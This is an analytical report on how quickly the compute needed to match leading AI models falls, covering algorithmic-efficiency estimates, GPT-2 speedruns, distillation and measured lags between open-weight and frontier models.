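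- **Reasoning training.** A reasoning model can reach a score with less training because it does more work per question. To complete the index, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about seven times as much text as the older Qwen model.

Scher accepts the first two as limitations. In response to the third, Scher argues that reasoning training is a real advance in method and that running a model costs little compared with what a malicious user could spend. This is reasonable if the worry is misuse, since a single dangerous success may be enough, but it is less convincing for a company that has to serve millions of users.

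The starting points are also unreliable. Few earlier, weaker models have both a score and a compute estimate, so GPT-4 counts as the first to reach each of the four lowest levels. A smaller model had probably reached some of them already, which would make the later savings look bigger than they were. At the highest levels, the slopes were between two- and elevenfold a year, but each rests on only two models released less than two months apart, and Scher gave them no weight.

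The people in this dispute disagree less than you would expect from their headline numbers. After considering other evidence, Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. One of the sharpest critics of the 60-fold figure agreed that threefold is too low. When asked for a forecast, this critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold in a year, but thought even that would overstate the real gain in capability. Anson Ho has also moved away from the threefold figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, when including training after the initial stage.

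Some estimates are lower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), points to nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a hundredfold gain, or a little under twofold a year, and guesses that better training data provided the largest part of it.

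These low figures conflict with the high ones less than they seem to. A follower can use better data, some of it from a stronger model, so an estimate that holds data fixed leaves out much of what reduces the compute a follower needs. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters for a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and never gets more.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Time to close a tenfold gap |
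| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach, same data and model size | 1.6-fold | 59 months |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 2.7-fold | 28 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 3.4-fold | 22 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, 15% score, major developers | 7-fold | 14 months |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Scher for MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Scher for MIRI, weighted average | 57-fold | 7 months |

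If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, the lag formula gives a lag of about ten months if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, and about five months if it improves 57-fold. The dispute over that rate therefore matters most for followers that cannot get more chips.

The rate at which compute requirements fall also matters for regulation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international ban on training runs above a compute limit, and cites a range of 3 to 60 for the factor by which requirements fall each year. A limit set at a tenth of what a dangerous model needs today would be safe for about two years if requirements fell by a factor of 3 each year, but for less than seven months if they fell by a factor of 60.

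### Catching up and moving ahead

All of these estimates concern a capability that some model already has. A leader instead needs to know how much new methods will improve its next model for a given amount of compute. There are good reasons to expect the two numbers to differ.

Catch-up efficiency compares the compute that two existing models needed to reach the same score. If one reached it in 2023 and another in 2025, anyone with good training records can divide the first model's compute by the second's. Measuring progress at the frontier requires a comparison with a model nobody has trained. To find out how much better methods contributed to GPT-5's performance, someone would have to train a model with 2020 methods and keep adding compute until it was as good as GPT-5, which nobody will pay to do.

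Researchers have to work out the answer from an assumption about what extra compute would have achieved. Ho and colleagues write capability as

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the value of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the best models, *b* rose by about 0.3 a year. With their central value for *k*, 0.168, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute to make the same progress with unchanged methods.

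The estimates of *k* come from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation contains models of different sizes trained in much the same way. The annual gain is fourfold with *k* from Llama 2 and 20-fold with *k* from Llama 3.1. The gain depends on *k* because, if extra compute is worth less, more of the observed progress must have come from better methods. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold a year.

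The equation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute for every developer, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales. The 2024 estimate of threefold a year has a similar problem, because it treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Ho reports a criticism from the economist Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

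Catching up is probably faster than moving ahead. Distillation can bring a smaller model close to its teacher with much less compute, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best available teacher. Followers also know that the capability is achievable, and often know roughly how to achieve it. But if extra compute improves leading models very little, even a modest improvement in methods can match the gain from a great deal of compute, so the estimate for the frontier could be higher than the one for catching up.

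Distilled models make it hard to measure how much compute a follower needs. Ho and colleagues leave them out of their main estimate because the training of such a model does not include the work that went into its teacher. Scher includes them, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice is right for a follower that can query the leader's models or download a good open one, but the estimate without distillation is closer to what a follower needs once it has lost that access. Neither dataset cleanly separates distilled models from the rest, because developers often do not reveal whether they used distillation.

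Tadepalli gives another reason not to add up efficiency gains as progress at the frontier. A developer whose models become cheaper to run can run more copies, but no number of first-year computer science students would equal one outstanding AI researcher. Similarly, being able to reproduce last year's model at a hundredth of the cost does not give a follower the ability to build next year's.

### Cheaper models to run

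People often cite falling AI prices as evidence that matching leading models takes little compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tracked the cost of running three tests at a fixed level of performance between April 2024 and November 2025. The price fell about fivefold a year on a test of graduate-level science and about twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about fivefold a year, but it was based on so few models that the data is compatible with no fall.

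The cost of completing a whole test is worth counting because the price per token can mislead. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and in some cases by much more. But newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question, so the user's bill falls more slowly.

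Prices can fall without models becoming cheaper to train, because companies may accept smaller profits when competition increases, and because chips improve. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer. They then divided out the improvement in hardware. The remaining price decline was about threefold a year, which they interpret as progress in algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation.

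Even that remainder is not a saving in training compute, because a price can fall when a developer spends more on training. Training happens once, while the price covers each use. Developers can train a small model for much longer than would be economical if training were the only expense, because every later answer is then cheaper. According to research that Tadepalli cites, cutting the cost of running a model tenfold takes roughly ten to a hundred times as much training compute.

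Distillation has a similar effect. Byrnes argues that it is the main reason for the threefold annual fall, because the small models that users pay for learn from the largest models and improve as those do. If so, the low price of a good small model depends on someone having trained an expensive large one. A follower that wants to stop depending on the leader has to pay for the large one too.

Lower running costs still help followers train models as well as serve customers. To train a reasoning model by trial and error, a developer has to run it on a huge number of problems, and generating synthetic data also requires running a model many times. But these savings are largest for capabilities that are no longer new. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the record-holders were larger and reasoned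 for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A follower that matched o3's training would still have needed enough chips to run its model at that setting.

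## Experiments that reach a known capability with less compute

Training records rarely show why one model needed less compute than another, because developers change their data, methods and teacher models together. In an experiment, researchers can change these one at a time. But frontier training runs are too expensive to repeat for this purpose, so many of the public experiments use hundreds of thousands of times less compute than GPT-4's training did.

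### Retraining GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, then its best language model, on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has since started a public contest to repeat the result. Entrants have to beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests as quickly as possible, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change the data, the model and the training method.

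Karpathy's $73 run took three hours in January 2026. By 4 March, the time had fallen to two hours and the cost to $48, according to the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025). RepoPilot, a website that summarises software projects, lists a 1.65-hour run from ten days later. At the same hourly rental price, that run would have cost about $40, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI paid.

The saving in the January run was about 590-fold. It breaks down roughly as follows:

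| Source of the saving | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer operations | 24 |
| Cheaper chips, for the same peak speed | 11 |
| Chips kept busier, and everything else | 2 |

The first factor compares nanochat's 4 × 10¹⁹ operations with about 10²¹ for GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure is uncertain because OpenAI did not say how many times it repeated the training text. Gundlach assumes ten passes and thinks the total could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

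The second factor, Gundlach's estimate of the hardware gain, may be too high because it uses a peak speed for the H100 that Nvidia quotes for 8-bit arithmetic, or for calculations where half the numbers are zero. The chip is half as fast in ordinary 16-bit training. At that speed, the hardware gain would be about 5.5-fold, close to Byrnes's figure of six, and the last factor would be between four and five.

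A follower that cannot buy newer chips would miss the gain from better hardware but could still get the other gains, most of which seem to be recent. Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 2024 for $672, and Gundlach estimates that this run reduced the number of operations only about threefold compared with OpenAI's. The price then fell another ninefold in under two years on the same type of chip. Karpathy's 2024 run and the later, cheaper run had to pass different tests, so the comparison is rough, but better chips cannot explain much of the difference in price.

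### Copying ideas and inventing them

Another contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, comes closer to isolating the effect of methods. Entrants all use the same text and eight H100 GPUs to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it predicts text to a fixed standard. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. The training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Gundlach found that almost all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, and only a factor of 1.1 from running them faster.

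METR also sorted the records by where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from a paper or a software library made training 6.7 times faster, and ideas adapted from earlier work made it another 3 times faster, so the contestants got about a 20-fold speedup by building on earlier work. Ideas invented in the contest added a further factor of 1.6.

These records are some of the best evidence that following takes little compute, but most of the gain came from existing ideas that nobody had yet applied to this model. The first 20 records, up to January 2025, came mostly from applying published research. Progress has since slowed. In June 2026 the company Recursive used AI to bring the record down to 77.3 seconds (Wang 2026). That is only a tenth faster than in March, a pace of about 1.5-fold a year.

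The backlog also explains why Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold a year is so much lower than the contest's rate of improvement, about sixfold a year up to March 2026. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, because many of the ideas date from those years. A follower that is behind on methods can improve much faster than 1.6-fold a year for a while. Once it has adopted everything available, it can improve only as fast as new ideas arrive.

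Finding a new improvement costs much more than copying an existing one. In a later analysis of the speedrun, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Someone who copies the record-holder's code can repeat the run for about 50 cents at nanochat's rental price.

Much of the labour behind one record from May 2026 went into changes that did not help. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes to the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters), the training schedule and the model's design. About a third failed at the first trial, and most of the others made the model worse or no faster. The successful change saved 0.6 seconds and takes about 15 lines of code, which are now public.

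Some of what contestants learn does not help elsewhere. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) found that many ideas from small models worked on larger ones, but that settings tuned on small models often did not. Some of the speedrun's tricks also failed in nanochat. Gundlach suspects that part of the progress consists of adjustments that help only at one size, although the speedrun's methods gave similar savings on a model 12 times larger, with 1.5 billion parameters. At least one of the speedrun's inventions, the optimiser Muon, has been used to train much larger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

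### Better data or better models

The speedrun keeps the training text fixed, so it leaves out the savings from better text, which may be larger. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published method of building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of method and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations for each model, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests.

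Patel and Han found that the newest combination of text, model design and training methods reached a given score with about 15 times less compute than the oldest, a saving of about 1.57-fold a year over six years. Measured separately, newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer model designs and training methods cut it by 3.7, which would multiply to a 44-fold saving. Multiplying separately measured improvements could therefore overstate progress considerably.

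The data had improved partly because there was more of it. GPT-2 was trained on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the public version of that collection has only about nine billion tokens. Later collections draw on much more of the web and use trained filters to pick out useful pages. Gundlach thinks text quality accounts for only a two- to fourfold saving, and that OpenAI could have saved much of the rest by using more text and repeating it less.

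Any follower could have had these gains, because the methods and the text were public. It is less clear whether the gains would be as large in a modern training run. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also did not test synthetic data, where access to a stronger model would help most.

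### Improvements that depend on scale

A method that fails in a small experiment may still work in a large one. Several of the optimisers that the Yale students rejected need more than 1,500 training steps to become effective, and the whole speedrun takes about 1,500 steps. The students thought these optimisers might do better in a longer contest.

Researchers compare a new method with an old one by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new one needs. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute. If the gain is the same at every scale, leaders and followers benefit equally. If it appears only in large training runs, a follower without enough compute for such a run gets nothing from it, even if it knows how the method works.

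In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested five changes on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and recorded how many steps each changed model needed to match a plain model of the same size. If the changed model never matched the plain one, they compared how quickly each reached the changed model's best result. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains, where a number below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

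| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some intermediate results, and sparse attention reduces computation by relating each token to only some of the earlier ones. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range, and rotary embeddings encode the order of the tokens. FlashAttention moves less data around the chip, which shortened training by a fifth to a third. The table does not show this saving because the number of operations stayed the same.

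Sanderson and colleagues call the two attention changes "compute-dependent" because they hurt the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one. They call the other three "compute-independent" and conclude that a developer could keep improving its models even if its compute were frozen. That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for the distinction. The combined gain from the compute-independent changes fell by half from the smaller model to the larger one, and neither compute-dependent change helped at either size.

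The larger model's results are also inconsistent. With sparse attention, it finished with a lower loss than the plain model, 3.42 against 3.54. By the study's own definition, the gain should therefore be above 1, but it is given as 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, although the difference in loss is tiny.

A more basic objection is that multi-query attention was meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, not to make training more efficient. In the original 2019 experiments, which Sanderson and colleagues describe, it barely changed the training time but made the part of the model that writes text 12 times faster. A test of training efficiency cannot measure that benefit. A developer also wouldn't need a huge experiment to discover it, because an engineer can calculate how much memory the method will save in a larger model.

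The larger gains in the study come from earlier papers, not from its own experiments. Sanderson and colleagues estimate the gain from the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, at 20- to 50-fold, and the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, at seven- to 11-fold. In one of the original translation experiments, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations did as well as an older model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. This comparison, which shows a gain of roughly 20-fold, fits within about the compute of two nanochat runs.

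An improvement can therefore help the developers with the most compute more than anyone else and still show up in a small experiment. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers on the study, reports this objection in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and attributes it to Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. Josephson replies that what leading companies call a small experiment may use hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders can get. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has described a process that fits both views, in which Google's researchers try many ideas on small models, test the promising ones on medium-sized models, and use only those that still work in a large run. A follower can do the first stage, but it has enough compute for only a few attempts at the later ones compared with a leader.

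### How the gain grows with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has better evidence that some gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed about eight times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly easy level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

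The reason is that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is *A* × *C*^−*α* with the old method and *B* × *C*^−*β* with the new one, where *C* is compute and *β* is larger than *α*. The compute-equivalent gain is then

gain = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*).

If the two exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same for everyone. If *β* is larger, the gain grows with *C*. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain from modern transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies an exponent of about 0.35. A developer with ten times as much compute therefore gains about 2.2 times as much from the switch.

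Most other improvements did not show this pattern. Removing several changes that developers had made to transformers since 2017 increased the compute needed by about the same factor at every model size. Few of these changes had reduced the compute needed by as much as a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

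The other change that helped more at large scale was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. An influential 2020 paper had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in small training runs but different results in large ones.

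Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements made between 2012 and 2023 add up to a 3,360-fold gain for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, but the gain might be only 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ operations. They conclude that better algorithms have helped larger developers more than smaller ones, and that limits on compute could also slow the discovery of new methods. Some methods may even hurt small models but help large ones, and a developer without enough compute to train large models would probably discard them.

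The size of these gains is uncertain. The 3,360-fold figure extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters to much larger ones, and it depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have performed at that scale. Researchers abandoned LSTMs before they had much reason to test this. The study also includes no experiments on training data and stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

Even if the estimate is right, DeepSeek is too large to count among the "smaller developers" here. Its V3.2 model took about 300 times as much compute as the run with the 3,360-fold gain. A company that size can use nearly all the scale-dependent methods that leaders have published, such as mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek trained V3, which uses this design, in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours, on better chips, to train a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better. Sanderson and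 colleagues caution that the models also differ in other ways, but DeepSeek was clearly large enough to benefit from the design.

Scale-dependent improvements therefore hurt universities and hobbyists more than the best-funded followers, who are mainly at a disadvantage in finding such methods. Once someone else has found one, copying it may take little extra compute. DeepMind's rule for balancing text and model size fits in a single sentence, and any developer could apply it to its next training run.

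Copying a leader's methods cannot remove the disadvantage of having less compute. If a new method makes performance improve faster with compute, the same compute gap produces a larger performance gap. If a leader had ten times a follower's compute, both would do better with transformers than with LSTMs, but the follower would be further behind.

### Training a small model on a larger one's answers

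Unlike published methods, distillation lets a follower train on the output of a leader's model, which has already done much of the learning. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with several smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. Four of these started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares their results on three tests: AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students; MATH, a broader set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

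| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The results depend heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model comes within five points of R1 on MATH but trails it by 24 on AIME. The smallest model solves most of the MATH problems but does only slightly better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis, estimates that reaching the same GPQA scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pre-training compute, and reaching the same MATH scores hundreds of times as much or more.

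The distillation took very little compute. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, or about four billion tokens by Ho's estimate. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter model once on all of them takes less than 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, several thousand times as much.

But this leaves out the compute used to train the Qwen models. Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which would mean about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the 32-billion-parameter version, nearly as many as for R1. A follower that had to train that model itself would save almost no compute by distilling R1 into it. With the 7-billion-parameter version, it would use about a fifth as much compute as R1 took, but get a noticeably weaker model. A follower can save a thousandfold or more only if it can also download a good open-weight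 model to start from.

### From copying style to copying ability

A few years ago, training on another model's answers seemed much less promising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The models learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and human raters often judged their answers to be about as good. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training examples covered well. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation.

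The R1 experiment used more than 25 times as many tokens, and R1's examples include long worked solutions, which give the student much more to learn from than a short finished answer. The student models were also better to begin with. DeepSeek's tests have definite correct answers, so a confident style could not have produced the scores.

The 2023 results are compatible with the new ones because distilled models tend to pick up a teacher's skills better than its factual knowledge. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Ho treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse than the full models on tasks that require recalling many facts.

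### How much distillation saves across many abilities

To measure the saving properly, someone would have to train similar models with and without a teacher and compare how much compute each needed to reach the same scores on a wide range of tests. In April 2026 Ho had no such experiment to rely on and described the evidence as patchy. The two best indications came from models that developers had built for other reasons.

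Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the models were the same size, it used about a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Ho treats a factor of six as an upper limit on how much compute distillation saved.

The other indication comes from OpenAI's mini models. Judging by their speed, Ho thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time. This probably understates the gap, because many everyday questions are too easy to reveal a difference, and Ho notes that GPT-5-mini falls further behind on some tests. Fewer parameters also do not necessarily mean proportionally less training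 compute, since the smaller model might have trained on more text.

Ho concludes that a distilled model might retain broad ability with several times less compute, but would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could. More data could help. The answers that MiniMax allegedly collected from Claude might contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its Qwen models. But a follower would still have to do some compute-intensive training of its own, because good reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires a lot of trial-and-error training.

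A follower outside the company also cannot use some forms of distillation. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still in training, so the smaller models could learn from its outputs on all of their training text. An outsider who pays for answers one at a time would find this much harder to copy.

### Inventing, copying and distilling

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could try to make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or distilling the leader's models. Ho judges each option by the earlier test of whether it helps that developer more than the leader.

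Ho doubts that invention will shift to labs with less compute. A shortage of compute can push researchers towards risky ideas that could save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has produced several influential methods. A leader may also be more cautious, because a failed experiment at its scale costs more. But leaders can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models while they had more compute than most of their rivals.

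Developers can copy a new capability quickly. In late 2020, DeepMind announced impressive results from AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it did not publish the details for another seven months. By then a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold from a general description of how AlphaFold 2 worked. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Ho estimates that it used about half as much compute. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies produced their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have used a tenth as much compute as o1, although Epoch AI's estimate of o1's compute is speculative.

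Ho still doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. The follower needs time to work out what the leader did, then perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader moves on. Followers also still have to experiment, even when they copy. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Leaders copy too, by reading academic papers, studying open models and hiring researchers from smaller companies.

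Distillation clearly favours followers because a leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. Ho's weak guess is that it narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

A method can help followers match a fixed capability later even if it helps leaders just as much. OpenAI could also use the ideas that made the speedrun 20 times faster, but those ideas still let people who could never have afforded to train the original GPT-2 match its abilities.

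## How many months followers trail, and with how much compute

The speedruns and small experiments show that repeating a known result can take very little compute, but not whether a company with fewer chips keeps up while the leader is still improving. Researchers study that by measuring the lag between released models.

Estimates of how far followers trail usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Most of the leading open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 came from Chinese companies, so this is close to comparing followers with leaders. The match is imperfect because OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models, and some followers keep theirs closed.

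### Turning scores into months

The simplest method is to compare two dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, starts from the day an open-weight model's parameters became public and looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

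Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a follower releases a better model, so it depends heavily on the measurement date.

Epoch AI deals with this by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a former leader if it came out ahead in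 at least 5% of the recalculations.

This test is generous because a follower that is probably worse can still count as level, and noisier scores make that more likely. The average lag was four months by this test, but six months when the researchers required the open-weight model to score higher.

For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The frontier had passed that level five months earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. But Kimi K2.6's margin of error runs from 148 to 159, so under the looser test it may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro and even with some later models.

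An analyst can also measure the lag on a single benchmark by dividing its scale into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measuring the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months for each.

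A 2026 analysis of this kind collected about 110 lags from 17 benchmarks. The lags were four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. Few benchmarks test every important model, so for each threshold the analysts had to judge whether an untested model would have reached it first. They left most of those judgements to an AI model and overruled some.

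CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If some students sit harder papers than others, their marks are not comparable, so the method estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students. The probability that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)),

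where *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance.

CAISI fitted this equation to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

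The equation gives each model a single number for capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index does the same, but uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its result on every task. If a follower is level with the leader in mathematics and a year behind in something else, both methods show only an average.

To measure how far open-weight models trail in cyber skills, the UK's AI Security Institute looks for older closed models that did about as well on the same tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks.

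### From two months to ten

The table lists the main results since October 2025, when Epoch AI put the average lag at three months. It includes CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) evaluates Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cyber tests. Epoch AI also tested how well models reason about 60 photographs from three IKEA furniture builds.

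| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models on the general index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Threshold analysis, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Threshold analysis, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | 8 months |
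| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months, or 2 at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 6 months |

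All of these lags are shorter than a year, so on most tests the best open-weight models do match the leader "a year later". But the range is wide enough to affect the argument about compute. With a catch-up efficiency of 3 and frontier compute growing fivefold a year, the lag formula gives a compute gap of about 2.5 times for a four-month lag and almost 10 times for a ten-month lag, after any savings that only followers get.

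### Why the measurements disagree

The estimated lag depends most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its tests before seeing any results, estimated a lag of eight months. Its scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show the source of the six-month difference.

| Test | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
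| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME (competition mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | Public | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% |

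V4 Pro is level or close on the first three and 14 to 17 points behind on the others, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. GLM-5.2 has a similar profile. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6.

One explanation is that followers train harder for the tests that customers look at. Epoch AI considers this plausible and accepts that it may have underestimated the lag as a result. Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, would also raise these scores, but training for a coding test at least makes a model better at that kind of coding.

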